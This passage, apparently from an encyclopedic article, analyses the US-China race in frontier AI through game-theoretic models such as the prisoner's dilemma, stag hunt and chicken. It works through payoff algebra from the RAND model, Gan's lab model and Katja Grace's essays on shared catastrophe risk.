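# Game-theoretic models of US-China coordination on frontier AI development

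## The games and their payoffs

The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and each cites the other as a reason not to slow down. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Scholars of international relations have long used a few of its simplest models to study arms control, trade and the environment, and writers on AI now use the same ones. The two most important here are the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If it is a stag hunt, each country would hold back as long as it was sure the other would too. A treaty that works in a stag hunt can fail in a prisoner's dilemma, so it matters which model fits.

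### What a model contains

A two-player game needs players, moves, payoffs and some assumption about what the players know. The players here are the two countries. Each has two moves. It can restrain, which means holding back frontier development by a pause or by a slower, safer pace, or it can race, which means going as fast as possible. Two moves each make four outcomes, and every outcome has a payoff for each player, a number for how much that player wants it. R is what a country gets when both restrain, and P is what it gets when both race. If only one country races, it gets T, and the country that restrains alone gets S. (The letters stand for reward, punishment, temptation and sucker's payoff.)

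Payoffs cover everything a government cares about. In AI, they include the first-mover advantage, which is what a country gains by reaching a decisive level of AI before its rival. They also include the shared catastrophe risk, which is the chance that racing causes a disaster, such as loss of control of an AI system, that harms both countries, whichever one caused it. Payoffs reflect the leaders' own valuations, which may be wrong. Jervis (1978) noted in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that decision-makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual situation.

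In the basic version, each country knows both countries' payoffs and must choose before it can see the other's choice.

The model treats each country as one decision-maker with one ranking of outcomes. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, pointed out that governments have factions and bureaucracies, unlike the prisoners and hunters in the textbook stories. Arms suppliers and defence planners, for example, tend to resist cancelling a weapons system even when the cancellation responds to a rival's actions. In AI, the companies that build the systems are also players with their own interests.

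The model also assumes that both sides agree on what "restrain" means, which they may not. Oye cites détente, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in writing on basic principles but held markedly different views of what counted as breaking them. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) went further, arguing that most of the analysis in such models happens outside the payoff table, in arguments about what the states prefer and what "cooperate" and "defect" mean in the case at hand. He added that there are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, so states have to bargain over its terms before they face the problem of enforcing it. A ceiling on the computing power used to train a system, for instance, would bind the country with more chips sooner than the country with fewer. The games below begin after the states have settled on one definition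 of restraint.

### Five orderings of the same four payoffs

The table ranks the four outcomes for one country, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other country has the same ranking.

| Game | R: both restrain | T: race alone | P: both race | S: restrain alone | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Race | Race | Both race |
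| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Restrain | Race | Both restrain; both race |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Race | Restrain | One races and the other restrains (two versions) |
| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Race | Race | Both race |
| Harmony | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Restrain | Restrain | Both restrain |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing only its own move. Finding one takes two comparisons. If the rival restrains, a country gets R by restraining and T by racing. If the rival races, the country gets S by restraining and P by racing. A move that gives the higher payoff in both comparisons is a dominant strategy.

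In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race, and each gets 2. Joint restraint would give each of them 3, but it is not an equilibrium because either country could get 4 by racing alone. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each shortens his own sentence by informing on the other, but if both inform, both serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

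The stag hunt goes back to Rousseau. Hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but a man who runs after a rabbit gets a small meal and lets the stag escape. Each player does better to show restraint if the other does (4 against 3) and to race if the other races (2 against 1), so joint restraint and a joint race are both equilibria. The table uses the usual ranking, but the definition requires only that R exceed both T and P and that P exceed S, so the order of T and P can vary.

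Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head for each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A country would like to race against a rival that restrains (4 against 3), but if the rival is going to race anyway it prefers to give way (2 against 1), because the collision is the worst outcome of all. In each of the two equilibria one country races and the other yields, and the contest is over who yields. (If players may choose by lot, the stag hunt and chicken each have one more equilibrium, in which both randomise.)

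Deadlock has the same dominant strategy and equilibrium as the prisoner's dilemma, but both countries prefer a joint race (3) to joint restraint (2), so they have nothing to negotiate. Oye relays the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that an observer of conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why two states missed a common interest. This is also good advice for AI, since a race between two countries is equally consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt in which cooperation failed, and deadlock.

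In a harmony game, restraint is the dominant strategy. A government has these preferences if it thinks racing is so dangerous to itself that it would hold back even if its rival kept racing. Oye gives an example from trade, in which a convinced economic liberal believes that open markets benefit a country whatever other countries do.

Small changes to the payoff ranking turn one game in the table into another. Swapping R and T in the prisoner's dilemma gives a stag hunt, swapping P and S gives chicken, and making both swaps gives harmony. Swapping R and P gives deadlock. Much of the dispute over AI is in effect about whether winning alone (T) is worth more than a shared pause (R), and whether falling behind while the other side races (S) is worse than racing alongside it (P).

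Jervis argued that if the costs of conflict rise until mutual defection is the last choice of both sides, the game becomes chicken. The neighbouring rows also show that this holds if each side still prefers exploiting the other to joint restraint (T above R). If each already prefers joint restraint to racing alone, the same change produces harmony, in which nobody has to back down.

Leaving out one of the four payoffs can hide which game is being played. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line to Seistan, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before. The writer favoured building, but he never mentioned the case in which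 neither built (R), and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. The writer's description of both building (P) as money spent for no gain implies that R was higher than P, which rules out deadlock. Whether Britain faced a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depended on whether the defensive advantage was worth the price of the railway, which the writer did not settle.

### One bad equilibrium, or two

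In a prisoner's dilemma played once, reassurance doesn't help. Even if American inspectors could prove that China was restraining, the United States would get 3 for restraint and 4 for racing, so it would race. Something has to change the payoffs. If the ranks are treated as amounts, and a country that races while the other restrains incurs a penalty of 2, then T falls from 4 to 2, R stays at 3, and the game becomes a stag hunt. But it is hard to find anyone who can impose that penalty on a great power. A lecturer in an international relations course on MIT OpenCourseWare warns students that changing the incentives is infeasible in many settings and "assumes away the problem". States can change some of their own payoffs. Oye mentions a superpower that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, which reduces both what it could gain from a surprise attack and its adversary's fear of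 one. He also warns that many such steps make the state that takes them easier to exploit. Repeated dealings can change the calculation too, since a country that cheats today may lose cooperation later.

In a stag hunt, mutual restraint needs no penalty to sustain it, because neither country gains by defecting while the other holds back. The difficulty is reaching mutual restraint when each country doubts the other. Jervis writes that a hunter might fear that another man does not understand the situation, cannot control himself at the sight of a rabbit, or mistrusts somebody else in turn. Voicing a suspicion makes defection more likely, because it gives the others a reason to expect it and so to defect themselves. Assurance helps, and it includes verification, which is how one country checks that the other keeps its commitments. Jervis thought that inspection could ease the problem where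 each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. He also recommended breaking one large transaction into a series of small ones, so that a betrayal does little harm and shows early. Neither measure binds a future government, and Jervis conceded that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will not develop aggressive intentions later.

Jervis attributes mistrust between countries with stag-hunt preferences to the security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer often makes others less safe. Between the wars, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy large enough to do that threatened any state with a coast or colonies. Leaders make the dilemma worse when they fail to see it. If they assume the other side knows their weapons are defensive, they will read its objections, or its own build-up, as proof of aggression. Jervis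 notes that states in a prisoner's dilemma have both offensive and defensive reasons to defect. In a stag hunt they have only the defensive reason, but a build-up looks the same from outside whether the country is frightened or greedy.

Games with multiple equilibria do not always call for assurance. In chicken, telling a rival that one is certain to hold back gives the rival a reason to race. In other games, both sides want to make the same choice but disagree on which choice it should be. Suppose that an American set of safety tests, adopted by both countries, is worth 4 to the United States and 3 to China, that a Chinese set is worth 3 and 4, and that two incompatible sets are worth 1 to each. Either common set is an equilibrium, since neither country would gain by abandoning it alone, so the dispute is over which set to adopt in the first place.

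In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), Snidal criticised the habit of treating every problem of international cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that solutions to coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas have different consequences for how stable and adaptable international institutions are. According to Fearon, Snidal and Arthur Stein both used this distinction to explain why institutions differ. Stein classed the superpowers' strategic arms talks as a prisoner's dilemma and the conventions on radio and air traffic as coordination games. Fearon rejected the choice between the two because most agreements involve a dispute over terms followed by a temptation to cheat. He is probably right about most treaties, but the distinction is still useful within a single treaty because the problems of choosing a standard and deterring cheating need different remedies.

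### Required confidence

How sure must a country be before restraint becomes the better move in a stag hunt? Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival's restraint. If it restrains, it can expect

pR + (1 − p)S,

and if it races,

pT + (1 − p)P.

Restraint is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Collecting the terms gives

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what restraint gains if the rival restrains, weighted by the chance of that; on the right is what restraint loses if the rival races. Solving for p yields the required confidence, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is the better move (at exactly that value the two moves tie):

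p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

From here on, the numbers are amounts as well as ranks. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the required confidence is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If restraining alone is worse, so that S = 0, the required confidence rises to 2/(2 + 1), about 67%, even though the ranking is the same and the game is still a stag hunt. With S = −7 it is 90%. Jervis describes the same effect in the stag hunt story, where a man who will starve if he does not eat that day is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and highly trusts his companions.

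Oye wrote that in games played only once, the likelihood of cooperation depends in theory only on the order of the payoffs, not their size. This is correct when a player has a dominant strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative and P − S is positive, so the inequality fails at every value of p, however large or small the gaps. In the stag hunt, Oye's claim holds only if the players are certain of each other. If they have doubts, two governments with the same ranking can reach opposite decisions if their payoffs differ in size. Chicken reverses the inequality. With the ranks in the table, restraint is the better choice only while the chance that the rival restrains is below 50%.

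The formula also shows which equilibrium of a stag hunt is safer to play, which game theorists call risk dominant. This can differ from the equilibrium with the higher payoff, which is always joint restraint because R exceeds P. In a symmetric game like this one, the safer move is the one with the higher average payoff against a rival equally likely to race or restrain. When S = 1, restraint and racing both average 2.5, so neither equilibrium is risk dominant. When S = 0, restraint averages 2 and racing still averages 2.5, so the joint race is risk dominant even though both countries would be better off under joint restraint. Racing is safer whenever the required confidence is above 50%, and restraint is safer whenever it is below. Two countries can thus agree that a joint pause would be best for both, believe each other when they say so, and still race because neither is sure enough that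 the other will restrain.

The conditions that Jervis says make cooperation more likely closely match the formula. They are larger gains from mutual cooperation (a higher R), a smaller loss for the side that cooperates alone (a higher S), a smaller gain from exploiting the other (a lower T), a worse outcome if neither side cooperates (a lower P), and anything that raises each side's expectation that the other will cooperate (a higher p). Starting from the 50% case, raising R from 4 to 6 lowers the required confidence to 25%, and lowering T from 3 to 2 lowers it to 33%.

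He gave particular weight to S. A state that can withstand being cheated may wait to see what the other does before responding, so it is under much less pressure to race first. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb centred on the value of S. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. A similar disagreement about AI would greatly change the required confidence, even if nobody changed their mind about how dangerous the technology is.

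### What the two countries might coordinate

"Restrain" can stand for quite different commitments, and the game may depend on which commitment it means. This is easy to miss because people speak of "cooperation on AI" as if it were one thing.

A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, has the most extreme payoffs. A government that expects to control superintelligence may rank building it alone (T) above every other outcome, which gives a prisoner's dilemma, or deadlock if it also prefers a joint race to a joint ban. A government that expects to lose control of it has little to gain from building it alone, so it prefers a joint ban (R) to T. Even that government may need to be very confident that its rival will comply, because being the only country to observe the ban could be disastrous if the rival's system turned out to be controllable.

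A commitment to slow AI development is a matter of degree. A country that goes slightly faster than agreed gains a little and bears only part of the added risk, which points towards a prisoner's dilemma. But the two sides can slow down in stages, so Jervis's remedy of small transactions applies. Agreeing on what counts as "slower" would be harder than agreeing on a ban, and breaches would be harder to tell from honest differences of interpretation.

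Common safety standards involve at least two games. Choosing a standard is a coordination problem in which the two sides disagree about the terms, as with the two sets of tests. Complying with it may be a stag hunt, if each side is willing to comply as long as the other does, or a prisoner's dilemma, if skipping the tests brings a useful lead.

Coordination looks easiest on incident notices, by which each country would tell the other about dangerous failures of its AI systems. If a warning helps the rival avoid an accident that would have harmed both, sending it can benefit the sender even if the rival sends nothing back, and the game is then one of harmony. But a notice may also expose a weakness or a secret capability. If that exposure harms the sender more than the warning helps it, each country would like to receive notices and send none.

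*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of scenarios for testing how language models behave in strategic dilemmas, makes similar distinctions. It associates capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and standard-setting with coordination games. The paper also used a language model to sort a catalogue of 1,612 AI risks into six such games. Of these, 604 involved real strategic interaction, and each fitted about three games on average, partly because the model was instructed to be inclusive. When two people then classified 30 of the finished scenarios, which stated what each side could gain or lose, they agreed on 26. A description such as "a race to build powerful AI" fits several games because it doesn't specify the payoffs.

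## The argument that the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma usually argue from the premises that the first country to reach a decisive level of AI gains a lasting advantage over the other, and that neither country can stop its rival by holding back. They conclude that racing is the better move whatever the rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reject that conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, but they describe it as the prevailing view and the basis of most criticism of a moratorium on superintelligence.

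### From a lasting advantage to a dominant strategy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the lasting advantage in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the Gulf War, in which a coalition led by the United States, with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence could fit decades of military research into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. If AI improved fast enough, a few months might do. He dismissed the hope of a safety treaty as "fanciful", since any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently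 left behind". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance.)

Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, for the premise that restraint does not stop a rival. The institute noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It argued that a moratorium in the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The commentator Hunter Ash, whom the 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, wrote of superintelligence that "winner takes all, and there is no pause button". He argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and can retaliate if struck, but that if a rival secretly builds a superintelligence it can control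 and switches it on, there is no time left to build one in reply.

Both premises can be true without making racing the dominant strategy. They show that a country should race if its rival races, because falling behind is worse than keeping pace (P above S). For racing to be dominant, it must also be the better reply to a rival that holds back (T above R). That depends on whether a win is worth the extra danger that racing creates, a comparison that neither premise includes. The institute's warning covers only the case in which China carries on and, like the British railway memorandum of 1903, leaves out the case in which neither side goes ahead.

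Aschenbrenner gives both of Jervis's reasons to defect, the offensive and the defensive. He wrote that arms control would be unstable because countries would have an incentive to break out of it and would fear that others would do so first. He also wanted the United States to build a large enough lead to use some of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. He values being first, but would accept a slower pace if the United States kept its lead. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, put the claim more cautiously, writing that AGI development "may become" a prisoner's dilemma if nobody intervenes.

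### An arms race in numbers

The traditional model behind this reasoning is an arms race. In the version in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, building a weapon lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country with the weapon takes 2 from a rival without it. If both build, neither can take anything. A country that builds alone therefore gets T = 2 − 1 = 1 and its rival gets S = −2, while each country gets R = 0 if neither builds and P = −1 if both do. These payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Building raises a country's payoff by 1 whether the rival is unarmed (1 instead of 0) or armed (−1 instead of −2).

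If building costs k and an armed country takes g, the two gains, T − R and P − S, both equal g − k. Building is the dominant strategy when g is larger than k, and restraint is the dominant strategy when g is smaller, so this arms race can never be a stag hunt.

The reason is that the model's only cost is the expense of building a weapon, which falls on the country that builds it. A country that stays unarmed loses what its rival takes from it, but pays nothing toward the rival's weapon. With AI, both countries also face a shared risk of catastrophe. Describing AI development as an ordinary arms race leaves out this risk, which could change the structure of the game.

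### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND included that cost in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In their model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace (called "restrain" here) and an accelerated pace ("race") that gives less priority to reducing risk.

Exactly one country goes on to develop AGI. It receives A, and the other receives B, which is what a latecomer gains from adopting the technology. If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If one races alone, the slower country's chance falls to x, which lies between 0 and 50%. Finally, if either country races, both pay a cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. Averaging over who comes first gives

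R = 0.5A + 0.5B

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c.

A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. R exceeds P by c, which is positive. P exceeds S by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is also positive provided that it pays to be first. The only open question is whether T exceeds R:

(1 − x)A + xB − c > 0.5A + 0.5B,

which simplifies to

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the edge from racing: the extra chance of being first times the added value of being first. If the edge is larger than the shared cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, R exceeds T, the payoffs otherwise keep their order, and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

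Suppose that A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. A country that races alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%. Being first is worth 8 more than being second, so racing alone gains the country 0.25 × 8 = 2 before the shared cost. If the shared cost is 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3. Each country does better by racing, by 1 if its rival holds back and by 2 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. If the shared cost is 3, the payoffs are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1. A country whose rival holds back then loses 1 by racing, so joint restraint is an equilibrium.

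Raising c from 1 to 3 does not change the best reply to a rival that races. Racing is still better by 2, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the danger and a country that holds back bears c anyway. The shared cost matters only when the rival restrains, because racing then creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. In the stag-hunt case, restraint is better if the probability a country assigns to its rival restraining exceeds the edge divided by c. That threshold is 67% at c = 3, 50% at c = 4 and 10% at c = 20.

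The RAND title names one of the two games that the model can produce. Abraham and colleagues describe both, but they do not estimate A, B, x or c, so the model cannot settle which game the United States and China are in. They nonetheless write in the report's preface that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until the countries design ways to coordinate that rest on common knowledge of the risks. This is a judgement that the two governments currently rate the danger below the edge, and it may be correct, but the algebra does not supply it. (Readers who check the appendix will find that its text mixes up which inequality makes racing dominant and which makes joint restraint preferable. The final condition is right.)

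*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar gap. It describes a "suicide region" in which countries race even though they expect to lose by it, because leading is still better than following. It also argues that voluntary pauses would probably fail because they don't change the payoffs. But it does not establish that leading is better than joint restraint, and countries can also race at an expected loss in a stag hunt. With c = 7 in the RAND example, P is −1 and S is −3, so a country that expects its rival to race will race too and expect to lose 1. Joint restraint would give it 6 and racing alone only 1, so it would keep to a pause if it trusted its rival to do the same.

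### Testing the assumptions

Several results of the RAND model depend on simplifications that RAND lists as limitations. The table shows the effect of changing one simplification at a time, starting from A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from RAND.

| Version of the model | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
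| Shared cost of 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| Shared cost of 3, but restraint means a complete stop | 6 | 7 | 3 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Shared cost of 1, but the second country gets 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 | Stag hunt |
| Shared cost of 1, but the first gets 2 and the second 10 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Restraint is dominant |
| Cost of 1 if one country races, 4 if both do | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | Chicken |

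The RAND model assumes that AGI is certain to arrive. Even if both countries show restraint, both get AGI and one gets it first, so the model describes an agreement to slow down rather than a ban. Under a ban, R becomes the value of a world without AGI, and x falls to zero because a country that keeps to the ban alone has no chance of being first. If a world without AGI is worth 6, the edge doubles from 2 to 4, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until the shared cost exceeds 4. A complete stop can be harder to sustain than a slower pace because the country that keeps its word gives up more. If a world without AGI is worth less than P, which is 5 when the shared cost is 1, the game is deadlock and neither country wants the ban.

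Superintelligence may also be impossible to build. In an unreviewed preprint, Roussel and colleagues model the two countries as unsure whether it is possible. Moderate uncertainty widened the range of cases in which a pause was the rational choice, since neither country could count on a sprint succeeding.

**The prize goes to the first.** The edge shrinks as B approaches A, and in the example a shared cost of 1 is enough to make the game a stag hunt once B is above 6. The second country might do that well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that very advanced AI may give a decisive advantage over a rival that has today's AI, but not over a rival that is only slightly behind. If progress is gradual, the leader may never be far enough ahead. They add that current cybersecurity cannot keep a state from stealing a model, and that a country about to fall behind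 might turn to sabotage or a military strike.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes what it calls the durable lead assumption. It cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reported that the scores of the best American and Chinese models on a public chatbot leaderboard were rapidly converging, and it notes that more efficient methods let competitors reach the frontier with far fewer resources. This is good evidence that leads were short at the time. It is weaker evidence about the period Aschenbrenner had in mind, when AI systems do much of the research themselves and a lead of a few months might grow. But he also thought that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, from poorly guarded American companies. If he was right, an American lead would last only as long as those companies could prevent theft, and faster American research would also speed up China's.

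Abraham and colleagues go further and mention a second-mover advantage, in which the country behind benefits from the leader's efforts. It could copy what worked and avoid paying for what did not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, includes such a channel in a model of two countries, where knowledge passes from the leader to the follower until the follower overtakes. If coming second is actually better than coming first, restraint is the dominant strategy. In the table, a country then gets 6 instead of 3 against a restrained rival and 7 instead of 5 against a racing one. It would most like the rival to race alone, take the risks and pay the research bills. (The RAND appendix ties this kind of game to slower countries being more likely to arrive first, but the payoffs produce it whenever B exceeds A and x stays below 50%.)

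The second-mover advantage is probably not that large for superintelligence, since a leader with a decisive military advantage could presumably stop others from copying it. The objection is stronger for less powerful systems. Abraham and colleagues point out that the prize in their model combines developing AGI with spreading and adopting it, and they cite evidence that the United States may care more about the frontier and China about widespread use. A country that expects to profit mainly from use loses less by being second.

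Accelerating development may also do little to help win the race. Abraham and colleagues suggest that it could cause minor accidents, provoke a public backlash and stall. In the formula, x would then move towards 50% and the edge towards zero, regardless of the size of the prize.

**Racing by either country harms both equally.** In the model, one racing country creates all the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two might be more dangerous than one. If one racer lowers each country's payoff by 1 and two lower it by 4, the payoff when both race (P) drops to 2, below the 3 a country gets by holding back while its rival races (S). The game is then chicken instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and a country that assures its rival it will hold back encourages that rival to race.

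The model also subtracts c from both countries' payoffs when the racing country loses and the careful one develops AGI. That makes sense if the danger comes from tension between the powers. If it comes from the badly made system itself, the model should subtract c only when the racer wins, which happens 75% of the time in the example. The expected harm from racing alone then falls to 0.75c, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until c reaches about 2.7. But restraint against a racing rival now has some benefit, because there is a 25% chance that the safer system arrives first, and it becomes the better reply once c exceeds 8.

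The assumption that both countries suffer equally, and agree on how much, is another matter, and dropping it can put them in different games.

### How much of the incentive comes from the contest

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, countries or companies may race for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates three of these reasons in a model of three AI companies during a takeoff period. The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stand to gain.

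Slowing down is useful in this model because it gives safety research more time. Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the period, so 1% means a reduction of 0.01. For N labs the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the odds depend on the date of arrival, and π is the prize's share of what the labs have at stake. With three labs, Gan's values give 8.3% a month. Discounting, the preference for getting money sooner, accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Harm to others adds 0.50 points, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest, in which each lab improves its own odds by reducing those of the other two. A rule binding all three labs would leave only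 the 0.25 points, since the labs would count all of the harm and none could get ahead.

At 8.3% the labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, and under the common rule they take 69. Gan also removed each force separately:

| What the labs respond to | Share of computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting, harm to others and the contest | 50% | 75% |
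| Discounting and the contest | 3.1% | 33% |
| Discounting and harm to others | 0.33% | 12% |
| Discounting only (the common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91% of the reduction. If the labs first count all the harm they cause, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger treats every advantage of speed, including better odds of winning the prize, as if it were three times as large.

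These figures depend on assumptions. Gan chose the 7.5% to make three labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability, which is itself an assumption, and did not measure how strongly the market rewards an early arrival. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's share becomes 69% or 20%, depending on the order, and averages 44%. If that probability is below about 12%, discounting and harm to others are enough to push the labs past the assumed speed. With these changes, labs still race faster than they would under a common rule.

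The model also offers some support for the view that restraint by one side does not stop the others. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their spending on capability from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much as before from going faster.

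Joint restraint fails in Gan's model even though the danger at full speed is 75%, whereas in the RAND model a large enough shared cost makes joint restraint an equilibrium. The results differ mainly because the models allow different moves. A country in the RAND model can only race or restrain, and racing brings the whole cost at once, while a lab in Gan's model can go slightly faster than agreed. A limit on speed may therefore be a prisoner's dilemma even between parties for whom an all-or-nothing choice would be a stag hunt.

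Gan's ideal form of open source would let the labs escape the dilemma. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This corresponds to B = A in the RAND model, where the edge disappears and any positive shared cost rules out a prisoner's dilemma. Between countries, this would require giving the rival every finding immediately, and Gan's analysis leaves out foreign rivals.

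With two racers instead of three, the required reduction in hazard falls from 8.3% to 5.0% a month, of which the contest accounts for 4.5%. These figures are not estimates for the United States and China, because governments have different stakes from the labs in Gan's model. Those labs can lose only their own stakes in a catastrophe, whereas a government that cared about its citizens would have much more to lose and more reason to slow down. A government might also value military dominance far more than a company values market leadership, which would give it more reason to race.

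## The argument that the race is a stag hunt

The argument that the AI race is a stag hunt rests on the risk that the winner's own system destroys the winner. If that risk is high enough, racing alone (T) is worth less than joint restraint (R), so a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race.

### From an arms race to a suicide race

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) compares three games that differ only in how likely AI is to destroy everyone. In all three, building AI lowers a country's payoff by 1. If only one country builds it and both survive, that country gains 10 and its rival loses 10. Destruction lowers each country's payoff by 10, whoever built the system.

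| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| Certain | 0 | −11 | −11 | −10 | Harmony |

If building carries no risk of destruction, the game is an ordinary arms race. If building means certain destruction, a case Grace calls a suicide race, restraint is the dominant strategy, because even a country that is doomed either way saves the cost of building. At a 50% chance of destruction, each country does best to copy the other. With these payoffs, the game is a stag hunt when the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Grace says the numbers are made up to show the pattern.

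Grace wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that one side in an arms race could always get ahead and win, whereas with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) ends with the same warning. Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice that can see riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person reasons that Bob may sprint, and that he himself would sprint more carefully than Bob.

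A more detailed model in her 2022 essay can favour holding back even against a rival that races. Each side divides its effort between capability and safety, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In her example, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A country that puts all its effort into safety gives up its 50% chance of being first, but it still does best because its work takes the rival halfway to full safety, and a safer victory for the rival is worth more than an unsafe one of its own. That ranking suits someone who cares mainly about how the future goes for everyone, but a government that regards domination by its rival as close to ruin could easily prefer an unsafe victory of its own.

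Companies and countries are plainly racing, but that isn't evidence that racing serves their interests. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) points out that people can play chess hard at an event that only gives prizes for checkers. It also describes cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. In a stag hunt, though, a country does better to race if its rival is racing, even if the rival is doing so by mistake.

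### Three dangers in *The Manhattan Trap*

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Supporters of a race to superintelligence assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and derives three dangers from them.

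One risk is war between the great powers. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power has to include the ability to stop it from retaliating, so a nuclear-armed rival would see a project seeking that advantage as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons to try to keep the war small. Better security doesn't solve this, because a rival that can't keep pace by stealing the results has more reason to use force.

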